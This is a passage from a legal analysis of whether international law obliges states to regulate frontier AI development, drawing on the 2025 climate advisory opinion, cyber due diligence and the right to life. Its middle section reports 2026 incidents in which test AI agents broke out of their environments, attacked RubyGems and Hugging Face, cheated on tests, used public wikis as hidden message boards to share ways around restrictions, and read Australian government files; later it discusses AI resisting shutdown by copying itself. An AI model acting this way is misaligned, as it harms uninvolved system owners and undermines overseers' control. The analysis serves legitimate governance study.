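| Part of the 2025 opinion | Paragraphs | Legal basis | Use for AGI |
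|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal and national climate plans | 222–254 | Paris Agreement | None directly |
| Money and technology for poorer states | 263–266 | Paris Agreement | None directly |
| Preventing harm, including by regulating companies | 132–139, 280–282 | Custom | Good for environmental harm, uncertain for other harm |
| Precaution, assessment and notification | 293–299 | Custom | Good, with the same limit |
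| Stringent diligence | 137–138 | Custom, applied to settled science | Weak on probability, better on severity |
| Several wrongdoers, causation and remedies | 430–438, 444–455 | General law of state responsibility | Good once a breach exists |
| Complaints by states that have suffered no harm | 440–443 | Custom on shared natural resources, and climate treaties | Uncertain |

The treaties also help to define what custom requires, so the division is less clear than the table suggests. The Court said in paragraph 313 that the treaties set standards judges can use to work out how much diligence is due. For example, a judge can compare a country's plans with the 1.5°C goal to decide whether it is cutting emissions fast enough, but would have no such figure for AGI. Non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can also help determine the diligence required (paragraph 287), so widely accepted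 standards for testing AI models might eventually give judges some of the guidance they lack.

Without an AI treaty, a host state also lacks two defences. It could not argue that a special treaty displaces custom, and it could not cite its compliance with one as evidence that it is meeting its customary duties. For climate change, the Court accepted that full compliance with the treaties suggests that a state is largely meeting those duties (paragraph 314). A state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies are lawful. An exposed state might ask a court to put the same burden on a government hosting AGI development, but this would stretch the Court's reasoning, which used treaties with nearly 200 parties as the point of comparison.

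### Fewer sources

AGI risk has far fewer sources than climate change. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, while every country emits greenhouse gases, from millions of power stations, vehicles and farms. A government could inspect all the frontier developers on its territory with a fairly small staff, whereas cutting emissions means changing how a whole population heats its homes and travels. A host state would therefore struggle to call such inspections an unreasonable burden.

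Causation would often be easier to prove, too. If a single model shut down East Africa's power grids, nobody would have to divide responsibility for the damage among 190 countries, as they would after a cyclone. The claimant would still have to identify the model and show that better regulation would probably have prevented the accident. Proving the second point could be as hard as anything in a climate case, but the two governments would be arguing about one event and one regulator.

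The small number of sources creates a different problem because the developers are rivals. Suppose American projects account for 0.07 percentage points of the illustrative 0.1% risk of extinction and Chinese projects for 0.03. If the United States stopped and China changed nothing, the risk would fall to 0.03%. But if China then hired the American researchers and raised its own share to 0.08 points, the risk would fall only to 0.08%. One country's restraint can also be offset in the climate case, since it may make oil cheaper for others, but each country usually keeps some of the benefit of its cuts.

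The Court did not accept a small individual contribution as an excuse for high emitters. It would probably also not accept a rival's conduct as a complete excuse if an American government argued that acting alone would be pointless. The Court said in paragraph 304 that states need not conclude treaties but must make good faith efforts to find "appropriate forms of collective action". If the same duty applied to AGI, a host state that blamed the race would have to show that it had seriously tried to negotiate an end to it.

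Whether the duty to cooperate applies is open to argument. The Court traced cooperation to the UN Charter, which covers economic, social and humanitarian problems as well as environmental ones, but it recognised a customary duty to cooperate only for protecting the environment.

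## The AI intrusions of 2026 and the duty to prevent digital harm

In 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing entered or misused other people's computer systems. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by searching the web and running programs. The known damage was modest, but these are probably the first incidents involving advanced AI that a government could try to bring under the no-harm principle.

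### OpenAI's agents

In the earliest known attack, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages on 11 May to RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. The maintainers suspended new registrations and had stopped the attack by 13 May, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. The maintainers did not know who was behind it.

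Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's internal agents. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers could not tell whether they succeeded. On 15 September, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating. According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems. If so, Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the company either could not find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet.

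Between 11 May and 2 July, OpenAI's agents also used six old wikis (websites that visitors can edit) as message boards to share answers to test questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter report in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that most of the activity was on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, where the agents made more than 15,000 edits. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, counts about 4,600 new pages, compared with the 2,640 that DseWiki has gathered since 2001. A moderator deleted up to 100 pages a day by hand while about 400 new ones appeared.

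Outside researchers found the wiki activity in late August. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters' sources, but the company acknowledged it only after Reuters published the story on 4 September (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model, and not as a security incident (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). The site's moderator had to delete the same pages under either classification, though the distinction may help a company sort its own reports.

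The most serious intrusion began on 9 July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with public models. OpenAI (2026) says the agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, and that they also used four accounts on four other services. Each company says its own staff detected the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble.

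| Victim | Operator's country | First known activity | First public link to OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | United States | 11 May | 11 September | 123 days |
| DseWiki and five other wikis | Austria (host) | 11 May | 4 September | 116 days |
| Hugging Face | United States | 9 July | 21 July | 12 days |

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files of a government health statistics agency. Albanese had expressed Australia's concern to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to News.at's *OpenAI-KI griff auf australische Behördenseite zu* (2026).

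### Incidents at other developers

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic began disclosing these cases on 30 July, and its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, counts four. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

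In one case, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents used a public page on GitHub, an American site for sharing code, as a message board. Most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the law firm Steptoe. Because the institute is part of the British state, Britain would be directly responsible if the tests broke an international obligation, and nobody would need to show that it had regulated a company badly. But the harm was slight, and Britain has long denied that merely entering another country's computers violates that country's sovereignty.

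### Which incidents crossed a border

The no-harm principle protects other states, so it does not cover an American company's intrusion into another American company. This excludes most of the harm in the best-known case, the intrusion into Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. The principle would apply if the agents had taken data belonging to foreign users. The RubyGems case is similar because an American non-profit, Ruby Central, runs the service.

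The location of Anthropic's victims also matters. According to Stanciuc, the European Commission asked in October whether the breaches at either company had affected any organisation in the EU.

The wiki is a clearer cross-border case, although its usual name is misleading. DseWiki is in German, but Cornelißen points out that it runs on a service belonging to Helmut Leitner in Graz, Austria, which makes Austria the obvious exposed state. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a second Reuters report by Satter and Seetharaman, reports other traces on a service run by the University of Toronto in Canada and on the personal sites of two Polish tech workers. The Australian case may be the strongest, because the victim was a government agency and Australia's prime minister complained in public.

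### The dispute over cyber due diligence

Lawyers have argued for years about what a state owes others when somebody on its territory hacks foreign computers. The best-known statement of this duty is in the second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), a study by legal experts invited by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Under its sixth rule, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The consequences need not be physical. Once the state knows of the operation, or should know, it must take feasible measures to stop it. The experts did not think it had to monitor networks in advance.

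The manual has no legal force, and governments have been more cautious. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that a state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory by digital means. They deliberately wrote "should" and presented this as one of several voluntary norms.

Many governments have since gone further and endorsed a binding duty. The NATO centre's online guide, CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, lists twelve: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Sweden. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom treat it as voluntary. The United States, which hosts most frontier developers, doubts that the duty exists. It told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and opinio juris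 needed for a general obligation.

The outcome depends largely on which side has to prove its case. If cyber due diligence is a new rule, its supporters need evidence of widespread practice and examples of governments stopping hackers because they thought the law required it. Statements from twelve mostly wealthy countries are not enough. But if the Corfu Channel rule already covers everything that happens on a state's territory, the doubters have to explain why computers are an exception. The second view is more persuasive. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1996, when it held that the existing laws of war apply to new weapons. However, the second view supports only a modest duty to act against a known operation that violates another state's rights.

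Even the modest duty may not cover spying. An OpenAI agent is not a state, so lawyers ask whether its conduct would have been unlawful if a state had done it. The Tallinn experts thought that peacetime spying does not in itself break international law, though the methods used might. If American spies could lawfully have read the Australian agency's files, the United States could argue that it had no duty to stop an American company's agent from reading them.

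The no-harm principle avoids this problem because it applies to harm even when the activity that caused it is lawful. Costa Rica relies on the principle in its published legal position, which holds that the customary duty extends beyond the ecological environment to non-physical harm to persons or property, including harm done through digital systems. That would cover the harm to a Kenyan shipping company that had to rebuild its computer systems after an intrusion. Costa Rica's view is useful as opinio juris, but its examples include disinformation and online incitement, and many governments would fear that such a wide duty would require them to censor speech.

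### A duty to monitor

A duty that begins with knowledge offers little protection if nobody is monitoring. Okwori argues that monitoring cyber networks and infrastructure is the most important step in preventing cyber harm, so the duty to prevent should include a duty to monitor. The wiki supports this argument because outsiders found the messages in August, almost two months after the activity had ended, when a duty to stop an ongoing operation could no longer help.

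There are two good objections to monitoring in general. Okwori acknowledges that monitoring can threaten privacy, since a government watching for hackers can also read its citizens' messages. The Indian research institute ORF says that developing countries may be unable to monitor large populations and many kinds of infrastructure, and that any duty to inspect should depend on capacity.

The privacy and capacity arguments against a duty to monitor are much weaker for frontier AI. An American regulator would need to examine the test environments of a handful of companies, not the private messages of 350 million people, and the companies already record much of what their agents do. The United States also has plenty of money and technical staff, so the capacity argument would excuse it much less easily than it would excuse Kenya. The regulator would still have to protect trade secrets, but an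 inspector can check whether a test environment connects to the internet without copying the model.

### Walton's proposal for liability

Beatrice Walton addressed a different weakness in the law in *Duties Owed* (2017), a note in the *Yale Law Journal*. Low-intensity cyber attacks do real damage but are too mild to count as a use of force, and victims often cannot show that such an attack broke a specific prohibition. Walton proposed treating these attacks as transboundary torts. A state would have a duty to prevent significant cyber harm to other states and to redress it when it happened, so disputes would be about the damage and who should pay for it.

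This would have practical advantages in AI cases. A host government could compensate a foreign victim without admitting wrongdoing, much as the Soviet Union did after Cosmos 954. The victim would also not need to decide whether an agent's behaviour amounted to hacking. In the wiki case, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site were a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

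As an account of existing law, though, the proposal has the same problem as earlier attempts at a general rule, because states have themselves accepted liability mainly for space objects. Walton was also writing about attacks in which states were involved. Making the United States pay for an accident that no official knew about at a private laboratory is a bigger step. Walton's idea would work better as the basis for a treaty under which the company pays first.

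### The comparison with pandemics

Miller's attempt to extend the Trail Smelter principle to COVID-19 is relevant because a virus, like an AI agent, can do great harm abroad without anyone intending it. In both cases, other countries mainly want to know whether the source country contained the danger and how soon it warned them.

Early warnings are valuable because some dangers grow. If cases of a disease double every three days, a 12-day delay means 16 times as many cases. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. No comparable treaty covers AI incidents. OpenAI took 12 days to publicly disclose its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion, and outsiders took almost four months to expose the wiki activity.

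The 2026 agents were less dangerous than a virus in one respect, because a developer could presumably end the activity by stopping its own tests. That difference would be much smaller if a system copied itself to computers in other countries. The exposed state also has a stronger claim than it would over a virus in one respect, because a company chooses to run a test and its government can set conditions in advance, whereas a virus can emerge from nature.

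Pandemics also show how punishing countries for reporting bad news can backfire. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. A government or company that expects similar treatment has a reason to conceal an AI incident. Rules for such incidents should therefore punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, at least when the damage is small.

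The law has done little to compensate the victims of pandemics. No government brought an international case against China over COVID-19. The US state of Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion in an American court in 2025, but China did not take part in the case, and Missouri may struggle to collect the money.

### The wiki case, element by element

Austria could show that the activity came from an American company, since OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. It is less clear whether the activity took place on American territory, because investigators traced some of it to Microsoft's cloud service, which has data centres in many countries. The United States has authority over OpenAI wherever the company rents computers, and the phrase "jurisdiction or control" in Principle 21 should cover that.

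State knowledge is much harder to prove. Some OpenAI officials knew, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. No American law required OpenAI to report such incidents, as a September article in Fortune (2026) notes, so the government had no reliable way of finding out. Austria could argue that the United States should have known, since its government was already paying attention to frontier models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a June order had set up federal reviews and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This shows a general awareness of danger, but not that federal officials should have expected test agents to take over an Austrian hobbyist's website.

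The claim would probably fail the requirement that the harm be significant. The International Law Commission understood "significant" to mean more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial. If the moderator spent 100 hours on the clean-up at €40 an hour, the loss would be €4,000. The wiki also gave up open editing after 25 years and now requires a password. That is a real loss to its users, but it is hard to value. Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour on the wider group of sites as "in some ways closer to spam" than to hacking.

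Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the wiki activity, told Reuters that her group had credible findings on 23 more sites. If Austria counted all the affected sites together, the pattern would look worse, but each state can claim compensation only for its own losses, and some of the sites were American.

Austria's strongest argument is that the United States failed to exercise due diligence. The United States had no reporting requirement and, as far as the incidents show, no effective check on whether companies had isolated their tests. Both measures would have cost little. The United States could not use the gap in its own law as a defense, because the Alabama tribunal rejected that kind of excuse in 1872. But a state has to take only the care that the foreseeable risk requires, and before May 2026 the United States could plausibly have said that the companies' own precautions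 seemed adequate.

Austria would need American consent to take the case to an international court. If Leitner sued the United States in Austria, he would face state immunity, which generally stops one country's courts from judging another country. An exception covers injury or property damage in the country where the court sits, but a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German website on international law, argues that it fails for cyber harm because victims must prove what a government knew about attacks that are hard to trace. A 2004 UN convention, not yet in force, would also require the person responsible to have been in Austria at the time. An ordinary lawsuit against OpenAI would be simpler because the company has no immunity, but €4,000 would hardly justify the expense.

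The most useful remedy would be a rule requiring companies to notify the people whose systems their agents have used. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He said responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind" the AI, not with the AI itself.

Australia could more easily show that the harm was significant if the files were sensitive. It has consistently treated cyber due diligence as binding, but Albanese's complaint to Altman is weak evidence of customary law, because calling a company's chief executive does not amount to claiming that the United States broke a legal duty. A diplomatic note making that claim would strengthen Australia's legal position more, even if Washington rejected it.

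### What governments know now

The incidents matter more for the next case than for claims about past ones. A state's duty of care grows with its knowledge, and by the autumn of 2026 the American government could no longer treat an escape from a test as speculation. On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about "hijacking public websites to coordinate rogue operations". One senator's letter does not prove what the executive branch knew, but the letter, the companies' disclosures and months of news coverage together make it very hard for the government to plead ignorance.

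Officials now know that agents have left their test environments at several companies, and that a company may tell no one for months. Reasonable care should therefore include a duty to report such incidents quickly, some outside checks on how companies isolate dangerous tests, and a warning to any foreign government whose country the agents reach. Britain has the same knowledge from its own institute's tests.

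A host government could only partly defend itself by saying that the companies are dealing with the problem themselves. OpenAI tightened its controls, briefly paused some training in August and promised a framework for reporting misalignment. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits", and the delay over the wiki supports his point.

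The incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that a failure would kill people, since the agents were mostly trying to get answers to test questions. Still, small past losses do not settle how much care is due to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one escape in 1,000 caused $10 billion of damage abroad, for example by disabling a power grid. The expected damage from each escape would then be $10 million, well over 2,000 times the assumed cost of cleaning up the wiki. Nobody knows the real probability, but a government that has seen several escapes in one year should at least try to estimate it.

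### The European Union's inquiries

The EU has responded through its AI Act and has not accused the United States of breaking international law. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune.

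In October the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned Hugging Face and Anthropic's three victims. By this account, they did not cover the Austrian wiki, the incident with the clearest link to the EU.

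By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had opened no formal case. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. OpenAI could add that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The Commission would reply that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that failing to assess the risks of internal research can itself breach the Act.

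The EU can pursue these cases without American consent because the companies want to sell their models in Europe. If the Commission opens a formal case, it could also establish what the companies knew and when they told the US government. An exposed state would need that evidence to show that the United States failed to take due care.

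## The argument that states are already obliged to regulate AGI

The European Commission can question OpenAI because the EU has passed a law on AI. Some lawyers argue that international law already obliges host governments to regulate AI development, whether or not their legislatures want to. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest case for this. The three law professors, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in five steps:

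1. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is greater than zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction.
3. The right to life obliges states to prevent threats to life as well as to refrain from killing.
4. This duty covers people abroad whom activities on a state's territory endanger.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development, including by private companies.

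They leave open what form the regulation should take.

### A risk greater than zero

For the first step, Druzin and colleagues rely on two familiar worries, that people might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, and that its goals might not match theirs. Even a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. If it had copied itself to other computers, shutting down one of them might not stop it. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also say that the same researchers put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a separate survey.

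Hardly anyone would deny that the risk is above zero, but this does little to establish a duty to regulate, since even a vaccine trial has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. A better threshold is the one from the 2011 seabed opinion, "plausible indications of potential risks", and public warnings from the people who build the technology probably meet it.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) argue that such warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh is a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Walton proposed the liability scheme for cyber attacks. Their call is compatible with the view that states already have a duty to regulate, but does not establish that they do. The warnings also help show that a host government could foresee the danger.

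### Whether precaution is binding law

Druzin and colleagues count AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and argue that waiting for proof could be fatal. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Their evidence that precaution is law includes the Rio Declaration, treaties on climate, biodiversity and chemicals, and EU court rulings that apply the principle to public health.

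Their footnotes also cite opposing authorities. The appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law it covers only the environment.

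Druzin and colleagues also don't make clear what kind of rule they mean. A general principle would need support from national legal systems. They mention that many countries have adopted precaution, but most of their evidence is treaties and international rulings, which would normally help to prove customary law.

The best reply is that an exposed state does not need precaution to be a separate rule, because due diligence is binding and the climate opinions confirm that it requires states to consider uncertain risks. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, two American law professors, take the International Court of Justice's opinion as support for precaution in environmental and climate law. In *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, they call the precautionary principle "surely applicable" to AGI. That is a reasonable moral conclusion, but the Court was discussing the environment, so the reply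 works best for harms such as an engineered virus.

Druzin and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that precaution was always meant to protect people. They point out that the Stockholm Declaration begins by calling "the natural and the man-made" environment essential to human rights, including the right to life. An exposed state could use this to argue that a power grid is part of the environment. But this wording comes from the preamble, and few lawyers would base a case on it.

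Several of the rulings cited for this argument show only that states may take precautions, not that they must. In the WTO dispute over France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it is "qualified and respected". That ruling would help Kenya defend a ban on importing a dangerous AI model, but it would not oblige the United States to stop a company from building one.

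### From the right to life to a duty to prevent

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, prohibits states from arbitrarily killing people. Neither this prohibition nor the UN's principles on business and human rights legally bind companies. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the state's separate duty to protect people from harm by others.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can violate it even if nobody dies. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights used a narrower test that required "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person. It has since applied a broader duty to dangerous activities such as operating rubbish tips and reservoirs. In a case about mudslides in Russia, it said that states must regulate the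 "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities.

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which arose from a spill of cyanide-contaminated water at a gold mine, is especially relevant to AGI. The judges did not find it proved that the pollution had worsened a nearby resident's asthma, but they still held Romania responsible for failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public. However, they based the ruling on the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

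Other cases support the argument less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. The methane explosion at the Turkish rubbish tip killed 39 people in 1993, two years after an expert report had warned of that danger. Methane explosions were already well understood, so the case supports a duty to act on a known hazard more than a duty to act on a disputed one.

Proponents of the argument also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained, though it did find violations of their rights to private life and culture. A government hosting AGI developers could likewise say that it still has time. An exposed state could reply that Australia can improve a sea wall that proves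 too low, whereas people might have no second chance after losing control of an AI system. For that reply to succeed, the state would need some evidence that control could be lost suddenly.

### Whether the duty protects people abroad

The fourth step is the most contested. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that causes it originates on their territory or under their control. Druzin and colleagues cite this opinion and say the principle "clearly" applies to AI. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of a state's responsibility when the activities of companies based there foreseeably endanger lives elsewhere.

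The United States rejects this reading. Under the 1966 treaty, each state must ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American officials have long argued that both conditions must be met. On that view, the United States owes no duty under the treaty to a Kenyan in Nairobi. The European Court also refused in 2024 to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. It feared that states would otherwise owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

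That fear is less persuasive for frontier AI, since a duty to supervise a handful of companies has a clear limit even if it protects billions of people. But this is an argument for extending the law, so the word "clearly" overstates what the law already requires.

The dispute matters less for extinction, though, because the United States undoubtedly owes the duty to people on its own territory, and a measure that prevented an AI system from killing all of them would usually protect Kenyans too. The objection is much stronger when the harm would occur only abroad, for example if an AI system disabled a Kenyan hospital's power supply.

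### An argument aimed at the United States

Some advocates of AI regulation apply the right to life specifically to the United States. It joined the 1966 treaty in 1992, so it must take adequate measures against foreseeable threats to life. Its 2023 plan for AI research listed existential risk from AGI among the long-term risks. It has the power to license and supervise the companies trying to build AGI. On this view, it breaches the treaty if it takes no serious steps to regulate them.

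The 2023 plan is good evidence that the government knew of the concern, and a later administration's change of policy does not alter that fact. The plan is weaker evidence that the government thought the danger was likely or close.

Individuals cannot bring complaints against the United States to the Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not accepted that procedure. It has agreed to let other states bring complaints if they have accepted the same arrangement. In principle, one of them could complain that the United States was failing to protect its own residents, which would avoid the argument about people abroad. The Committee could help the two governments reach a settlement but could not order the United States to do anything. American courts would not help much either, because the United States joined the treaty on the understanding that its courts could not enforce the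 treaty's rights directly.

### How this differs from the no-harm principle

Druzin and colleagues base the duty to regulate companies on the right to life, and they rely on precaution to address scientific uncertainty. They mention due diligence and cross-border harm, but they do not build their case on Trail Smelter. This avoids the hardest questions about the no-harm principle, since the right to life covers a death whatever caused it.

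The disadvantage is that human rights treaties mainly govern how a state treats people under its authority, whereas the no-harm principle was designed to protect foreigners. An exposed state should therefore use both arguments, though even together they might not cover the hospital power failure.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, stay closer to the traditional cases. They describe due diligence as a standard of care within a "patchwork" of duties, including the Corfu Channel rule, the no-harm principle, human rights law and the law of war. Most of their examples involve ordinary AI. For instance, if companies in one country use facial recognition software on ethnic groups abroad that it was never trained to recognise, the companies' government should have known that the software could fail, because this weakness is well documented. By the same reasoning, a government cannot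 excuse its inaction by saying that AI is unpredictable.

Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm principle was never confined to the environment, and that state practice supports applying it to some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. These examples support an exposed state's case, but they come from varied disputes and treaties and do not prove a general rule about digital harm. Just Security likewise describes the duty of care over AI agents as protecting companies and individuals in other countries, not only their governments.

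However, Coco and Dias's view of when a breach occurs is less helpful to exposed states. They say a state must act before harm occurs but breaches the Corfu Channel rule only when another state's rights are violated. They also think a state breaches the no-harm principle only if harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. That would make both duties useless against extinction. But they wrote the chapter in 2021, and the 2025 climate opinion points the other way. Druzin and colleagues' position is also stronger here because a breach of the right to life does not require a death.

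### Unknown probabilities and the cost of regulation

Critics object that AI's benefits are certain but its existential risk is speculative. John McGinnis, a law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which is different from requiring benefits to exceed costs. If two testing programmes would catch the same failures, the cheaper one is cost-effective. A government can use this test to choose between programmes, but not to decide how much safety to buy. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution who nevertheless accepts a wide margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

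Even a very low probability of extinction would justify a $1 billion testing programme to a government that counted the lives of everyone in the world. Suppose the risk is one in a million and the programme would reduce it by a tenth. At $10 million per life, the programme would be worth $8.3 billion.

Suppose instead that a halt to development cost $1 trillion and removed the whole risk. For the same government, the halt would be worth the money only if the risk were above about one in 83,000, before counting any deaths that the delay might cause. International law does not prescribe this kind of calculation, but the example suggests that a host government could reasonably be required to test models now, while experts continue to argue about a halt.

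Druzin and colleagues sometimes go further, suggesting that regulators should keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood", and that developers should have to prove safety. Nobody fully understands today's chatbots, so this standard would probably ban them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in Pulp Mills. Requiring developers to disclose their safety evidence would be more realistic, since they hold most of it.

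### Whether a weak law would be enough

A duty of conduct does not guarantee safety, so a host government might pass a short law requiring companies to publish safety policies, then say it had met its duty. Courts also usually let governments choose how to meet such duties. If such a law were enough, the argument would achieve very little.

But states have a limited choice of methods. The European Court has said that regulation must suit the special features of the activity, particularly the level of risk to life. A rule that companies must publish a policy, with no check on whether they follow it, would be a poor fit for a risk of extinction. The diligence standard also requires enforcement, so a claimant could ask how many inspectors the government had and what they had found.

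A claimant would still struggle to show that a government had done too little. Without an international standard, a court would be reluctant to say that, for example, 50 hours of testing were too few. Druzin and colleagues therefore have a stronger case that states must regulate AGI than that they must require any particular level of safety.

### Rival developers

If either the United States or China slowed its companies down, the other might build AGI first. Druzin and colleagues accept much of this. They describe developers and governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

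A rival's conduct is a poor legal excuse. The articles on state responsibility allow a state to suspend some of its duties in response to another state's breach, but only those it owes to the state that committed the breach. A Chinese breach would not release the United States from a duty it owed to Kenya. Coco and Dias cite a similar warning in the Red Cross's commentary on the law of war, that states should not adopt weapons "because of a fear that others will develop them".

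The practical objection is more serious, because due diligence requires only reasonable measures, and restraint that merely moved development elsewhere might not reduce the danger. The strength of this objection depends on the measure. A rule that companies must report escaped AI agents within a day would hardly affect who builds AGI first. Secure test environments would cost somewhat more. The objection is strongest against a long halt by one country, which could shift a great deal of work abroad.

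The race may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two governments values mutual restraint at 10, mutual racing at 4, and restraint while the other races at 2. If racing alone is worth 12, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and each should race whatever the other does. If the danger reduces that value to 8, each should hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so, and inspections could provide that trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Nobody knows which numbers better describe the two governments' views.

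The duty to cooperate, which the climate opinion affirmed, also weakens the excuse. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and Britain over a nuclear fuel plant, the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required both countries to exchange information about the risks and look for ways to deal with them. China formally proposed an international AI institution in July 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog. China might still refuse inspections, but the United States could test its sincerity by asking for them.

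In their earlier article, Martin and Kelly suggest starting with a narrow treaty among the leading AI states, as the nuclear powers did with the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. The treaty would regulate only the conditions in which companies develop AGI, not other AI. They concede that verification would be much harder than for nuclear weapons. Even if existing law already required regulation, such a treaty would be useful because it would specify what the regulation must contain.

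### What diligence would require in practice

Testing has the firmest legal basis because both the no-harm principle and human rights law require states to assess serious risks. Coco and Dias want assessments throughout a system's life, from design to use. They also suggest that states avoid machine learning if nobody can explain a system's decisions, and perhaps return to older software that programmers can check. Applied to general-purpose models, that would rule out all of the most advanced ones. It would be more practical to require independent testing of the largest models during training and before companies use them internally.

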